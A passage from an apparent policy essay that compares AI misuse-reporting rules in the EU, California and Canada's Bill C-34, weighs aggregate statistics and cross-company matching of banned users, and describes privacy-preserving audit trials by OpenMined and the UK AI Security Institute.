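Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice promise to make a first report of disruption to critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within 10 and other serious harm within 15. They also promise to analyse the cause, including the inputs that led to the harmful output, so the regulator could receive some of the prompts involved. If only the customer had a copy of those prompts, the company would have to get them from the customer.

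California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers a narrower set of "critical safety incidents", such as harm from a catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to report it to an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have given developers 72 hours to report any AI safety incident.

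The EU and Californian reporting duties mostly concern harm that has already happened or a model that has gone badly wrong. A provider that bans a would-be attacker before any harm occurs would normally have nothing to report under either. China's rules for deepfake services go further by requiring providers to keep records of illegal or harmful content and report it promptly to the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025).

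The Frontier Model Forum argues for precise definitions of what must be reported, because too many minor reports could hide the serious ones. It also warns that companies will tell each other less if sharing a near miss triggers a duty to report it. Its members would have to obey the reporting laws, so they have an interest in keeping them narrow, but the second warning is plausible for any voluntary exchange of information.

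### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. It is best known for banning children under 16 from social media accounts, but it also covers large chatbot services and smaller ones that the government designates as risky.

Under the text that the Parliament of Canada published at first reading, companies wouldn't have to search for harmful content, although later regulations could make them block uploads of child abuse material. A new commission would issue guidelines on when to notify the RCMP in cases where there are "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. That threshold is much lower than the one OpenAI used in 2025, which was credible and imminent planning.

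Companies would also have to publish any criteria of their own for contacting the police, how many notifications they made, and which agencies received them. The public version would leave out the circumstances of each case. Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* notes that this requires companies to disclose a policy but does not require them to report users.

If a user expresses an intention to kill or harm themselves or commit serious violence, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. The model can do this without sending the text to anyone.

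Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, which is campaigning against the bill, expects a different result. He argues in the Epoch Times that companies can't find every such statement without monitoring everything. Because the duties are vague and penalties can reach 3% of global revenue, he argues, companies would protect themselves by storing more data and sending doubtful cases to the police.

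Neilson is right that software would have to check every message for the crisis rule to work. Neilson's claim that a "crisis service" might mean the police is weaker, because the bill requires companies to direct the user to the service, not to forward the conversation. But a company would have an incentive to over-report if it feared blame for the next attack more than a complaint from a wrongly reported user. The bill also requires companies to keep records showing that they comply, and leaves the details to regulations. If those records included flagged conversations, the rule would conflict with zero retention.

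The Department of Justice Canada's legal review, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection from unreasonable search among the rights the bill affects. The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that British Columbia wanted the bill to go further.

The bill could still change. Geist (2026) reports in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that a parliamentary committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November, and criticises how many issues the bill leaves to future regulations. On 1 December the responsible minister, Marc Miller, said the government was open to amendments (Global News, *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*). Miller had cited Tumbler Ridge in defending the bill before the committee (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026).

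### Totals for a regulator

To see whether a danger is growing, a regulator can start with totals. Canada's bill would provide a count of police notifications from each large chatbot service. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to publish an annual report from 2027 with anonymous, combined information about incidents. Neither would reveal a conversation, and secure aggregation could hide each company's figure if the regulator needed only the sum.

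Regulators usually want to know which company has a misuse problem, but totals are easy to misread. When OpenAI loosened its referral criteria, its referral count could have risen without any increase in threats. A company that barely monitors its users will report very little misuse and may look safer than a careful competitor. Comparing companies would require common definitions and some check on how thoroughly each one monitors its users.

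Totals also arrive too late and say too little to stop a particular person.

### Matches between companies

If one company bans a user for trying to build a weapon, a second company could use a shared identifier to find which of its own accounts to examine, without seeing the first company's prompts. Private matching could keep the rest of both companies' lists of identifiers hidden.

Sharing signals this efficiently also spreads mistakes. If one company wrongly bans a toxicologist and others treat the match as proof, the toxicologist could lose access to every major model without learning where the error began. Lantern reduces this risk by using signals to supplement each company's own checks, but a company that stores no prompts may have little to check. Determined attackers can also avoid a match by using a new email address and payment card.

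A government that received the matches would learn about specific people, so this would work much like a police referral. If the government also chose the entries and required companies to check them, that would raise the problem of a growing list and, in the United States, the constitutional problem with mandatory searches. A regulator that only oversees companies may not need names. It could ask how quickly companies respond to matches and how often they correct mistakes.

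### Audited access

Some questions can only be answered from the underlying data. An auditor might want to know how often a monitor flags harmless conversations in French compared with English, and the company may not have calculated it. OpenMined, a non-profit, has built software that lets outsiders get such answers without seeing the data.

Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe two trials. The first, in 2023, involved the French video platform Dailymotion and the Christchurch Call, a coalition that formed after the mosque attacks to combat extremist content online. It worked as follows:

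1. Dailymotion put data about its videos, and how strongly its algorithm recommended them, on a secure server.
2. It gave outside researchers made-up data in the same format so that they could write and test their code.
3. The researchers proposed a question and submitted the code to answer it.
4. Dailymotion reviewed both, ran the code on the real data and returned the result.

The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately favour sexually suggestive videos. They never saw the viewing data, so neither side had to go through a long legal review. OpenMined ran similar projects with Twitter and LinkedIn.

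The second trial involved Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. The institute wanted to test a model with biology questions without showing them to Anthropic, and Anthropic wanted to keep the model's weights from the institute. They put the questions and the weights in a trusted execution environment, which produced certificates showing that it had run only the code both sides had approved. Anthropic could read that code in advance. After setup, the test took less than two hours.

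In place of real secrets, the trial used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and biology questions that were also public. It showed that a government and a company could share control of a test, but it produced no new information about a dangerous model. Beers and Toner say that using the largest models would take significant engineering work.

Neither trial examined records of misuse. Beers and Toner think the simpler method could also analyse chatbot logs, for example to find out how often a model gives abusive answers. An outsider could then check a company's misuse figures instead of accepting them. But this would work only where someone has kept the logs, and a company could cheat by deleting awkward records first. OpenMined has proposed ways to detect such deletions, but the trials didn't include them.

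In every OpenMined project that Beers and Toner describe, the company could also refuse any question, and a company with something to hide would presumably do so. Beers and Toner suggest that legislation could compel access for important research.

Canada's bill would do this in part. The new commission could accredit research organisations and order a company to give them data it had used for its published safety plan. But that data would exclude conversations between users and the chatbot. Researchers could study how often users complained about harmful answers and what the company did next, but they couldn't check the company's decisions against the conversations.
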